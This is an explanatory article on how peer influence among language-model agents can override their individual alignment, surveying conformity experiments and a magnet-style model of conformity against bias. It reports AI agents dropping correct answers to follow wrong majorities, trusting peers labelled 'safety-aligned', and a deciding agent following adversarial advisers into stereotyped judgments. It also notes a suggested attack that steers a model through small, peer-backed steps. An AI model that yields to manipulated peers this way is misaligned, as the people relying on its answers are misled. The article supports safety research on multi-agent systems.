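# How social influence among AI agents can override their individual alignment

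## Why aligning each agent may not align the group

Social influence among AI agents is the tendency of language models to change their answers in response to one another's output. Developers mostly align and test models one at a time, but companies increasingly run them in groups. A group can settle on a position that its members would not take alone. Researchers in AI safety, statistical physics and computational social science study when this happens and whether anyone can predict or prevent it.

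A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Repeatedly drawing from those probabilities produces an answer. An agent is a language model that receives information, including what other agents say, and produces a decision or a message. A population is a set of agents that repeatedly see and respond to one another's outputs. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) lists finance, defence, energy, social media and personal assistance among the fields that already use multi-agent systems.

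### What a test of one agent establishes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as the problem of getting an individual AI system to act on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Training on large amounts of text makes a model fluent, and alignment training then shapes how it behaves. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers then test the model with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) and with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

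These tests measure how often a model behaves acceptably on the prompts that testers tried, and one can reasonably expect about the same rate on similar prompts. But prompts full of other agents' opinions are mostly unlike the ones tested. Hammond and colleagues point out that red-teaming usually assumes the attacker is a malicious human user. Quadir, who announced the group-size study for City St George's, University of London, adds that evaluators almost always examine one agent alone, and that the few who examine groups use one fixed size.

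### How the group makes its own inputs

Other agents influence an agent through text in its prompt. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) assigned one of two opinions to each of fifty copies of the same model. At every step, they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 with the opinion each supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. They shuffled the list and gave the agents new random names each time. The prompt did not recommend agreement or include the agent's previous answers.

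Agents can also influence each other through memory. In the experiments by Flint and colleagues, agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt described its last five encounters and nothing about the wider population. In a variant, the agents also sent each other short justifications. The models stayed fixed throughout, and only the text they received changed.

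That is enough for the argument that good agents need not add up to a good group:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on its input, and a test of one agent samples inputs that contain a task and no peers.
2. In a population the input also contains what the peers said. "Forty-five of the 49 others support B" is a condition that the test left out.
3. The agent's answer goes into the inputs of the others, so the population produces its own conditions as it runs.
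4. A shift can therefore feed on itself. One agent's move to B makes the next agent's list slightly heavier with B, and the population may end up, and stay, in conditions that no tester sampled.

Every agent in such a group could still pass its original test if tested alone, and the agents need not have conflicting goals. Hammond and colleagues make a broader claim, that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous outcomes. Their claim differs from the argument here because it rests largely on strategic failures, such as being unable to cooperate. They also make a point closer to this argument, that a system that performs well in isolation may face a different distribution of inputs once other learning agents are present. The inputs of De Marzo and colleagues' agents shift even though those agents do not learn.

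The four steps show that the solitary test leaves a gap in the evidence, but not that anything bad results from it. The argument would fail if agents ignored their peers. If each of fifty agents picked A 80% of the time whatever the list contained, about forty would pick A, just as the solitary test predicts. Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, saw something similar in an exploratory experiment where 25 agents drew on a shared canvas. Each could see the whole picture and had instructions to do something together with the others, yet each elaborated its own design and no common form appeared. But when Auber limited how much the agents could describe and introduced conditional imitation, the drawings converged.

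Agents can also respond to their peers and still return to the position they favor. In experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, populations of agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" even when nearly all of them started on fossil fuels. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", populations that started evenly split settled on self-identification, but when 45 of the fifty agents started on biological sex, virtually every run stayed there. De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference as a contest between conformity and bias. Social influence is therefore necessary for this kind of lock-in but far from sufficient.

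Testers could also catch this problem by including peers in the test. When fifty agents choose between two options, an agent's peers can split in only fifty ways, so testers can show it every possible count. They can't do this when agents exchange free-form messages, because there are too many possible messages to try.

### How the concern developed

This worry predates the experiments. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI concerned one human delegating to one system. They doubted that the world would stay that simple, because whoever builds a powerful system has reason to sell copies, competitors have reason to reproduce it, and outsiders will want a share in controlling it. They called this the multiplicity thesis. As a warning, they cited the stock market "flash crash"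 of 6 May 2010, which arose from interactions among competing parties' trading algorithms. As a reason for less concern, they noted that people might coordinate the use of such systems by ordinary political means, as they did when they banned ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987. They left the question open but argued for preparing anyway.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) adapted a model of contention in human populations to score misalignment across many agents and problem areas. The score measures disagreement, so a unanimous group would presumably get a low misalignment score whatever it had agreed on.

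"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies the failures of groups of agents as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Conformity doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because conforming agents do coordinate, aren't in conflict and need no incentive to collude. It fits better among the report's risk factors, which include network effects and feedback loops.

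*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper that treats alignment as a dynamic and social process and emphasizes the risk of conformity. It warns of groupthink, in which members adopt one party's values at the expense of everyone else's, and calls for test environments that can detect misalignment between interacting agents. Its evidence on groupthink comes from human groups. Its premise that individuals must differ in personality, values or cognitive capacity before social dynamics can misalign them looks too strong, because Flint and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues each found that groups of identical models departed from the standard the study had set.

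### Misaligned by which standard?

Writers call a group "misaligned" when it departs from any of three different standards: human values (what people want or ought to want), what its agents choose alone, or what the same group chooses when it starts evenly split.

Flint and colleagues compare what a group does with what its agents prefer when alone. They state that a gap between the two is distinct from misalignment with human values, and they make no claim about which outcomes are desirable. De Marzo and colleagues call a population collectively misaligned if it would settle on A from an even split but a lopsided start leaves it on B. They also write that such a population would deviate from human values, but that follows only if human values favor A. For many of their hundred opinion pairs, including tea against coffee and mandatory against voluntary voting, nobody could say which option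 human values favor.

Another of their pairs of options is cats and dogs. We can compare it with an invented safety decision, whether to release software that has failed a safety test. We assume that a group starting evenly split on either question would choose what its agents choose alone.

| What happens | Against human values? | Against the agents' solitary preferences? | Against the group's even-start choice? |
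|---|---|---|---|
| Agents lean towards cats; most start on dogs, and the group stays on dogs | No, nothing is at stake | Yes | Yes |
| Agents lean towards holding the software back; most start on release, and the group releases it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents lean towards release; most start on holding back, and the group holds it back | No, the group does better than its members | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns do not distinguish harmless results from dangerous ones or lucky rescues. The cats result also may not carry over to the software, because a model has little reason to resist its peers about pets, whereas alignment training may have given it a strong lean on safety. Gemma's behaviour on energy shows that a strong lean can overcome a large opposing majority.

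The assumption behind the table can also fail. In the study by Flint and colleagues, Llama agents individually preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more settled on "gay", even though they started with empty memories and no majority to follow. This is misalignment if the baseline is what agents prefer alone, but normal behaviour if the baseline is the group's own unforced choice.

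### Describing a group with one number

Predicting any of this requires a model of how opinions change. Opinion dynamics provides such models by studying how simple rules for changing one's mind add up across a population. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) traces the first such model by a physicist to 1971, and *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is a newer review.

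When agents choose between two options, A and B, the collective opinion, m, is the share holding A minus the share holding B. If seven agents in ten hold A, m = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If all the agents agree, m is +1 or −1, and if they split evenly, it is 0. Physicists use the same quantity for magnets, where it measures how much the atoms' magnetic moments point the same way.

In the voter model, a randomly chosen agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. Suppose ten agents are all neighbours, with seven holding A and three holding B. The next step adds an A-holder if one of the three B-holders is chosen and copies an A-holder, which has probability 3/10 × 7/9. It removes an A-holder with probability 7/10 × 3/9, which is the same number. These two probabilities are equal at every split, so the average number of A-holders over many runs stays at seven, although each run fluctuates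 until everyone agrees. Since every run ends with either ten A-holders or none, the average can stay at seven only if 70% of runs end with all ten on A. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto state the general result that the chance of consensus on an option equals its starting share.

Majorities have a stronger effect in the majority-rule model, associated with the physicist Serge Galam, than in the voter model. *Statistical Mechanics and Social Sciences* (2013) describes the majority-rule model as acting on all the members of randomly chosen groups at once. If the groups have three members, all three adopt the view that at least two of them hold. When a share p of a large population holds A, a random trio has an A majority with probability 3p² − 2p³. If every agent is in one trio per round, a starting share of 70% rises to 78%, then 88%, then 96%. A starting share of 30% falls just as fast. The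 dividing line is an even split, so the 70% share that gave A a 70% chance of winning in the voter model makes its victory close to certain here.

Nobody writes such a rule for a language model, so it has to be measured. De Marzo and colleagues compare their procedure to the voter model, but they let the agents choose their own answers. They measure a response curve, which is the probability that an agent picks an option as a function of how many others hold it. In the voter model, this curve is a straight line.

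Predicting a group's behaviour from that curve usually relies on the mean-field approximation, which treats every agent as if it responded to the population average. In the group of ten with seven on A, an A-holder sees six other agents on A and three on B, a collective opinion of 0.33. A B-holder sees seven on A and two on B, or 0.56. The approximation uses 0.4 for both. Suppose that at 0.4 an agent picks A with probability 0.8. An agent chosen at random for an update holds A with probability 0.7 beforehand and 0.8 afterwards, so the number of agents on A rises by 0.1 on average and m drifts upwards. The drift stops where the probability of picking A equals the share of agents already on A.

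One number is enough here because these agents respond only to how many others are on each side. In Flint and colleagues' model, agents respond to up to five remembered encounters, which makes 1,365 possible memory states, and the mean-field equations track the share of agents in each state. The approximation also assumes that any agent can meet any other, and it ignores chance. In a group of ten with seven on A, three chance switches are enough to put B ahead, even if the average drift favours A. In a group of ten thousand with the same share on A, it would take about two thousand.

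## How far one agent yields to what others say

Predicting a group's behavior requires first knowing how a single agent responds to its peers. In the 1950s, psychologists developed a way to measure this in people, and most tests of language models copy it.

### Asch's lines, and two reasons to yield

The psychologist Solomon Asch sat one real subject in a room with six to eight confederates, who posed as subjects and followed a script. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. On the critical trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer before the subject's turn. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that 123 subjects answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials. Later writers more often quote 32%, from a 1951 publication. When a single ally gave the right answer, the error rate fell to about 5.5%.

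Asch's conformity effect has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated his experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. On political questions, 38% of answers followed the group. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, about three quarters of Asch's subjects gave in at least once, but about 68% of all answers given when the group was wrong were independent, which the usual account leaves out.

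In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people yield to a group. Under informational influence, a person treats other people's answers as evidence about what is correct, and may start to doubt their own eyesight. Under normative influence, a person goes along to be accepted or to avoid conflict, even if they can see that the others are wrong. A secret ballot should remove normative influence but leave informational influence intact.

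An agent has no friends to lose. For language models, "normative" can only describe which features of a prompt change the answer.

### Replacing the confederates with text

The design is easy to use with AI agents, because they already encounter their peers as text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, asked models factual questions, kept the ones they answered correctly, and asked again inside an invented dialogue where up to nine participants had already given the same wrong answer. Every model conformed to some degree. Confusion from the extra text was apparently not the cause, since a Llama model's accuracy barely fell when the invented participants gave a variety of wrong answers. Models yielded more when they had been less confident in their original answers. Across 57 school and university subjects, the Llama model tended to conform less where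 it was more accurate (a correlation of −0.78).

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested how models respond to peers who have been right in earlier rounds. They ran their benchmark, BenchForm, which has 3,299 reasoning questions and six scripted peers, on 11 models. When the peers gave wrong answers with no earlier rounds, five representative models abandoned 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. When the peers had first been right for several rounds, the models abandoned 31.3%. For Llama 3 70B, the share rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five.

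BenchForm also has a "doubt" condition, in which the peers are wrong for several rounds and then right. Here the models abandoned 47.2% of their correct answers, even though the peers were now giving those same answers. This looks more like distrust than conformity, though Weng and colleagues count it as conformity.

Asking an agent whether it conformed is an unreliable way to detect conformity. When Weng and colleagues asked models about responses already counted as conformity, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260.

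### Frontier models and plausible answers

A question asked once shows whether the answer flipped, but not how close the model was to flipping anyway. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore asked each question a hundred times. They tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. The task was to fill the blank in ten sentences of the kind found in American college entrance tests:

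1. The model filled the blank freely, 100 times. Words that came up at least five times counted as preferred, and the most frequent was the favourite. For a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest, GPT-6 Luna's favourite was "relentless".
2. Another model supplied words that had never come up in those 100 answers. Some were near the favourite in meaning, some at a medium distance and some far away.
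3. The tested model then chose between four options, 100 times, with no peers. Two of the options were the pair of words under study and two were fillers.
4. It chose 100 more times for each group size, after reading the answers of one, two, five or ten invented participants. They all backed whichever word of the pair the model had picked less often alone.

The conformity shift is the share of answers that match the participants' word when the group is present, minus the share that match it when the group is absent. If a word's share rises from 20% to 69%, the shift is 49 percentage points.

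| Pair on offer | Mean shift with ten peers | Questions with a significant rise at some group size |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite and another preferred word | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Favourite and a near word | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| Favourite and a medium word | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| Favourite and a far word | 0 points | 0 of 60 |
| Near word and medium word | 43 points | 47 of 60 |

One invented peer produced a shift of 22 points between preferred words. The average shifts grew with up to five peers, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. For GPT-6 Sol, they fell over that second range. With ten peers, the shift between preferred words was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all these cases the agent departed from what it prefers when alone, but the choice between two synonyms matters little.

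No model moved by more than 2 points on any type of question that involved a far word. If alignment training makes harmful options as unattractive to an agent as far words are here, ten unanimous peers in a single prompt may not sway it. That would fit the result for a population of Gemma agents, which returned to renewable energy after starting out nearly unanimous for fossil fuels.

But peers may still influence the agent when this experiment records a zero. Suppose that unanimous peers always multiply the odds of their answer by nine. A word that the model picks 30% of the time alone would rise to 79%. A word that it picks once in 10,000 times would rise to only about nine in 10,000, and a hundred trials would very likely miss it. On this reading, the peers have the same influence in both cases, and the agent resists in the second because its initial preference is so strong. A weaker preference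 would protect it much less.

In the last row of the table, the model had written neither the near nor the medium word in 100 free answers, yet peers shifted its choice between them by 43 points when its favourite wasn't an option. So how firmly an agent resists its peers depends on which options it has. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could exploit this by leading a model through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents. They didn't test whether that works.

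They also label the preferred words as informational influence and the other words as closer to normative influence, and conclude that the informational kind is stronger. This mapping seems shaky because a near-synonym that a model didn't write in 100 tries is still a decent answer, so peers who choose it may be providing information. The test most like Asch's is the one with the far word, a poor answer that all the peers endorse, and the models didn't conform at all in that test.

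### Whose majority it is

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, knowledge questions and logic puzzles. Each question had one correct answer, and they scored only questions the model had already solved alone. When seven scripted peers gave the same wrong answer without explanation, the models switched to it in 13.3% of trials, well below the human rate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 49 points above, because a model is harder to persuade on a question it has solved than on a choice between synonyms.

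Soffer and colleagues then assigned the agent and its peers to groups. In one version, the agent belonged to Group Blue and its peers to Blue or Green. In another, the groups were AI assistants and humans, and in a third, they were the agent's own model family and GPT models. In some runs, one of the seven peers was an ally that gave the correct answer. The table shows how often agents adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three versions.

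| Wrong majority comes from | No ally | Correct ally from the agent's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Labelling a majority as outsiders generally made it less persuasive, and the least meaningful label, Group Green, had the largest effect. A wrong Green majority persuaded Blue agents only 4.2% of the time. Human majorities were the exception, at 11.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the unlabelled baseline. Soffer and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewards deference to people, or because models assume that unlabelled participants are human.

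One ally nearly eliminated conformity among Asch's subjects. For the models, an ally without a group label left average conformity about the same, at 14.1%. Five of the 12 models conformed more, while the four largest conformed slightly less. Smaller models mostly kept to the wrong answer until the correct peers were close to outnumbering the others. An ally from the other group made a wrong majority from the agent's own group more persuasive. When the majority were AI assistants and the one correct peer was a human, agents followed the majority 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when no human was present.

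Earlier findings on dissent are inconsistent. Weng and colleagues found that one dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's rate of misled answers from about 30% to about 40%, while Zhu and colleagues found that a dissenter reduced conformity even when the dissenter was also wrong.

When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority halved to 6.7%. The rates for majorities from the agent's own group (8.1%) and the other group (5.6%) no longer differed reliably from that. But developers who turn reasoning off to save money bring the group effects back. Soffer and colleagues also cite work in which reasoning made models less willing to accept a correct consensus.

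In a further experiment without step-by-step reasoning, agents adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt described their peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited systems. They did so 19.6% of the time if the prompt left their own status open and 23.5% if they shared the label, compared with 6.2% when the peers had no label and the agent's status was open. The rate was highest, at 35.8%, when labelled agents faced a labelled majority and the only correct peer had no label. The label was an unverified statement in the prompt and had no bearing on whether the answer to a science question was right.

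### When one agent has the last word

Many systems send several agents' opinions to one agent that makes the decision. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) built such a system with five advisers and varied how many they instructed to argue for a wrong answer, from none to all five. These advisers gave reasons, unlike Soffer's scripted peers.

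Some questions described a situation involving people of different genders or races without enough detail to say who had done what, so the right answer was "unknown". With GPT-4o in every role, accuracy on the gender questions was 97% with honest advisers, 96% with two adversaries, 83% with three and 17% with five. A reasoning model, o4-mini, did no better on the race questions, where its accuracy fell from 99% with honest advisers to 67% with three adversaries and 28% with five. When the text did contain the answer, o4-mini still scored 72% against five adversaries. These errors come closer to misalignment with human values than most results of this kind, because the deciding agent picks a person without evidence.

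The adversaries' arguments and capability mattered as well as their number. Lengthening a lone adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about 10 points on questions where the text contained the answer. Adversaries also did more damage when they ran a more capable model from the same family. Appeals to expertise or logic lowered the 14B model's accuracy on exam questions but had no additional effect on the 7B version.

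It is unclear how much of this is conformity. The deciding agent was instructed to combine everyone's input into one conclusion and to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so an agent that reports the majority view is arguably doing what it was told. The sharp fall once three of the five advisers are adversaries is what one would expect from an agent that takes a vote. The result matters for anyone building such a system, but it is weak evidence that the agent would give in without those instructions.

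### Named and secret ballots

To isolate normative influence, an experimenter has to hold the information fixed. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did this by asking whether a group of 20 should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. They gave the agent a private preference in the prompt, then told it that a few colleagues favoured the other fruit. In one version everyone could see how each member voted, and in the other the ballot was secret. The agent received the same information about its colleagues' opinions in both versions, so that information can't explain any difference in how it voted.

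When four colleagues disagreed with them, four of six models switched their votes more often if the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but switched far more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B hardly switched under any condition. Five of the six also showed informational influence, switching more when the colleagues had inspected the room's walls and lighting.

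Four models were more likely to follow a speaker when given a fictitious record of past meetings in which others had backed that speaker. In three models, some of this influence carried over to a stranger wearing the same colour of shirt. One model showed the opposite effect, and two never switched.

So some models respond to social stakes that they don't have. They most likely learned this from training text full of people who behave this way, which is also how Soffer and colleagues explain their group effects. Bito and colleagues compared the changes that the two kinds of prompt produced inside Llama 3.1 70B. They found that the changes pointed in different directions in the early layers, and took this as a hint of separate mechanisms. But sentences about a ballot and about wall colour would probably produce different internal states even if the mechanism behind conformity were the same.

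### When yielding is a mistake

An agent should sometimes change its answer when its peers disagree. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of A on a question with two options, and each of its peers is right 70% of the time. Each independent answer of B multiplies the odds of B by 7/3. Three such answers make B 76% likely, so the agent should switch. If the three peers are copies that share the same mistakes, their answers count as one, B is only 37% likely, and the agent should stay with A. An agent that starts out 99.9% sure of A should switch only if at least nine independent peers say B.

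By this standard, much of the behaviour above is sensible. Models yield more when they are unsure and when their peers have been right before. The levelling off after five peers could also be reasonable, if a sixth participant giving the same answer adds little new information. Soffer and colleagues score only trials where the agent was right and the peers were wrong, so every switch counts as an error, but the agent cannot know it is in such a trial.

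A better test is whether an agent yields more to good advice than to bad, and Weng and colleagues measured both. When its peers gave the correct answer, Qwen2 7B adopted it on 98.7% of the questions it had got wrong alone. When they gave a wrong answer, it went wrong on 95.3% of the questions it had got right alone, so it was more or less copying them. The figures for Qwen2 72B were 56.1% and 28.9%, so the larger model was at least somewhat selective.

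Other results are errors however one weighs the evidence. Membership in Group Blue is irrelevant to a logic puzzle. Replacing a wrong peer with a correct one from the other group also made the wrong answer more attractive, even though a majority of six against one is weaker support for an answer than seven against none.

### What one round with invented peers leaves out

Soffer and colleagues defend scripted peers because an agent sees only text, so a live peer's answer and an invented one look the same to it. That holds for a single answer, but in a running population the peers also change their minds, partly because of what the agent has said. A script can't show which majorities would form, or whether an agent that holds out would win the others over. BenchForm's earlier rounds suggest that history matters, but they are scripted too.

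Most of these experiments also concentrate on unanimous peers, which is one end of the response curve. An agent might pick B 10% of the time when none of its peers hold B and 90% of the time when all of them do. If the probability rises in a straight line between the two, a large group that starts entirely on B will drift to an even split. If it stays close to 90% until the peers are almost evenly divided and then drops steeply, the same group will stay mostly on B. A test with unanimous peers would give identical results in both cases, so predicting the group's behavior requires measuring how the agent responds to divided peers and fitting the whole curve.

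## Conformity against bias: a two-force model

De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice between two opinions changes as its peers go from nearly all supporting one to nearly all supporting the other. They did this for a hundred pairs of opinions and summarised each resulting curve with two numbers, one for how strongly the agent follows the majority and one for which option it leans towards. They used those numbers to work out which populations can get stuck on the option their members like less.

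### The experiment

Each population consisted of fifty copies of one model, with no memory of earlier steps. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions and then picked its own. The experimenters could start a run with any split between opinions A and B. If a reply matched neither option, a program discarded it and the agent kept its old opinion.

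De Marzo and colleagues did this with nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and the commercial models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. All are well behind the best models of late 2026. The pairs of opinions ranged from capitalism against socialism to pizza against pasta, and the prompt gave only their names.

Populations of Gemma 3 27B agents could stay on either side of the choice between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, but those choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels ended on renewable energy. The model and procedure were the same, so a theory has to explain why only the first pair of positions can trap a population on either side.

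### The response curve

The formula that De Marzo and colleagues fitted is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P(m) is the probability that the chosen agent answers A. The collective opinion, m, ranges from −1 when everyone holds B to +1 when everyone holds A. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and equals 0 when its input is 0. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts its output to a probability between 0 and 1.

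The conformity strength, β, sets how steep the S-shaped curve is. At β = 0, the agent answers A or B with equal probability, whatever its peers hold. At a very high β, it almost never answers A when the share of peers holding A is below some threshold, and almost always does when the share is above it. At β = 2, switching 10% of all peers from B to A multiplies the odds of an A answer by about 2.2.

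The bias, h, shifts the curve sideways. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so h measures how large an opposing majority it takes to cancel the agent's lean. That majority is 55–45 for B when h = 0.1 and 65–35 when h = 0.3. If h is above 1, the agent favours A even when every peer holds B.

The earlier paper *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) modelled only conformity, the first of these two forces. It named the options with random letters and kept swapping the names so that the agents had no reason to prefer either option. A curve with β as its only parameter fitted nine of the ten models tested. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went slightly against small majorities. When the researchers used "yes" and "no" instead, the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the names could not cancel the effect. Real opinions are more like "yes" and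 "no" than like random letters, so the two-force model adds a second number for bias.

Okawa (2026) used essentially the same formula in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* for a different procedure, in which all the agents see one another's answers from the previous round and update at the same time.

### Why a magnet?

Physicists have used this mathematics for over a century. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) recounts that Pierre Curie published measurements in 1895 of how magnetism in iron, nickel and magnetite changes with temperature, and that Pierre Weiss proposed a model in 1907 to explain them. A magnet contains a huge number of tiny magnetic moments, which can be pictured as arrows pointing up or down. Each arrow tends to line up with the others, while heat disturbs it at random. An outside magnetic field pulls all the arrows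 in the same direction.

Weiss assumed that each arrow responds to the average of the rest. In *Curie-Weiss magnet*, Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski (2013) credit the mathematician Mark Kac with the version in which every arrow interacts with every other, and with naming it the Curie-Weiss model. When the model is applied to agents, opinions replace the arrows. A larger β corresponds to a lower temperature, since a colder magnet has less random jostling, and h corresponds to the outside field.

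The model assumes that everything interacts with everything. That is only a useful simplification for iron, but it is true in this experiment because every prompt lists every other agent. The model therefore arguably suits these fifty language models better than it suits iron. The comparison requires only an S-shaped response and a population in which everyone responds to the same total, not any deeper similarity between language models and magnets.

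### From one agent to the group

Give each agent on A the value +1 and each agent on B the value −1, so that m is the average. An agent picked at random has an expected value of m before its update. Afterwards it has the value +1 with probability P(m) and −1 otherwise, which gives an expected value of 2P(m) − 1. Putting in the response curve, this is tanh[β(m + h)]. One update therefore changes the collective opinion, on average, by

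{tanh[β(m + h)] − m} / N

where N is the number of agents. The drift stops when

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

This is the self-consistency equation. Its solutions are the values of m for which agents who see a collective opinion of m give answers that average to m.

The equation has no closed-form solution, but it can be solved with a graph. *Statistical Physics* (2013), a short course for engineering students, uses this method for the magnet. The right-hand side is plotted as an S-shaped curve and the left-hand side as a straight diagonal line. The group's possible equilibria are the points where the two cross.

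Without bias, the curve passes through the centre with slope β. If β is 1 or less, it crosses the line only at m = 0, so the group stays mixed. If β is greater than 1, it also crosses once on each side of zero. The crossing at zero is then unstable, because a small push towards A shifts the agents' answers by more than the push, which carries the group further. At the outer crossings the curve is flatter than the line, so the answers shift by less than the push and the group returns to the crossing.

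A positive bias h favours A. If h is small, all three crossings remain, but the dividing point moves towards B, so the group has to start closer to B to end up there. If h is large enough, the dividing point meets the stable state on the B side and both disappear, leaving only the state near A. On this theory, the gender pair has three crossings and the energy pair has one.

### A worked example

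The table shows how likely an agent is to answer A when β = 2, for two strengths of bias. Support for A grows when this probability is higher than the share of agents already answering A, and shrinks when it is lower.

| Share of the group on A | Probability of answering A, h = 0.1 | Probability of answering A, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 8% |
| 13% | 7% | 15% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
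| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

With h = 0.1, the stable states are at m ≈ +0.97 and m ≈ −0.93, and the dividing point is at m ≈ −0.20. In a group of fifty, the stable states have about 49 and about two agents on A, and the dividing point has about 20. If fewer than about 40% of the agents start on A, the group drifts to near-unanimous support for B, even though every agent leans towards A.

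With h = 0.3, the probability of an A answer stays above the share of agents holding A until nearly everyone holds it, so there is no trap. But the group moves slowly when the two are close. When 13% of agents hold A, the probability of an A answer is only 15%. If a round is as many updates as there are agents, then, ignoring chance, a group that starts entirely on B has only 13% on A after five rounds and needs about eleven to reach an even split. Someone who stopped watching after five rounds might well think the group was stuck.

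Conformity can also amplify a bias that agents already have. In the same example, with h = 0.1 and evenly split peers, an agent answers A 60% of the time, but a group that starts evenly split usually ends with about 99% on A. If A is the harmful option, conformity has turned a mild lean into near-consensus without any trap. Okawa saw this when agents assigned tasks, such as coordinating a security detail or arranging food, to a woman's or a man's name. In debates between copies of Llama 3.1 405B with little randomness in their output, a moderate gender bias became almost complete agreement within a few rounds. This departs from human values if those values oppose stereotyping. De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" for the reverse case, in which the majority keeps the group on the option its members lean against.

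### Where the trap ends

The trap disappears at the bias where the curve only just touches the line. At that point the two meet, so m = tanh[β(m + h)], and they have the same slope:

β{1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]} = 1

Since the tanh equals m there, the slope condition becomes β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives |m| = √(1 − 1/β). Solving the self-consistency equation for h gives h = (1/β)·arctanh(m) − m, where arctanh undoes tanh. Putting the two together,

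|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·arctanh√(1 − 1/β)

Physicists call this boundary the spinodal line. At β = 2 it lies at a bias of 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27, so a bias of 0.1 leaves a trap but a bias of 0.3 doesn't. The boundary rises with β, from 0.05 at β = 1.2 to 0.14 at 1.5, 0.43 at 3 and 0.61 at 5. It approaches 1 as agents come closer to always following the majority.

Below the boundary, the state that goes against the agents' bias is metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but not forever. De Marzo and colleagues write that such states can persist indefinitely, which holds for an infinitely large group. In a finite group, enough chance switches in a row will eventually carry the group over the dividing point. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the model implies that every ten agents added multiply the average time to leave this state by about five, and the time to leave the favoured state by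 about two hundred. A few hundred agents can therefore stay in the unfavoured state for longer than anyone would run them, even though ten agents would soon leave it.

Chance also works in the other direction. With the same numbers, a group of fifty that starts evenly split would end up on B in about one run in twelve, so "what the group chooses from an even start" means what it usually chooses.

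### How many pairs can trap a population

De Marzo and colleagues plotted every pair as a point on a phase diagram, with β on one axis and the size of h on the other, and drew the boundary across it. More than 60% of the pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini).

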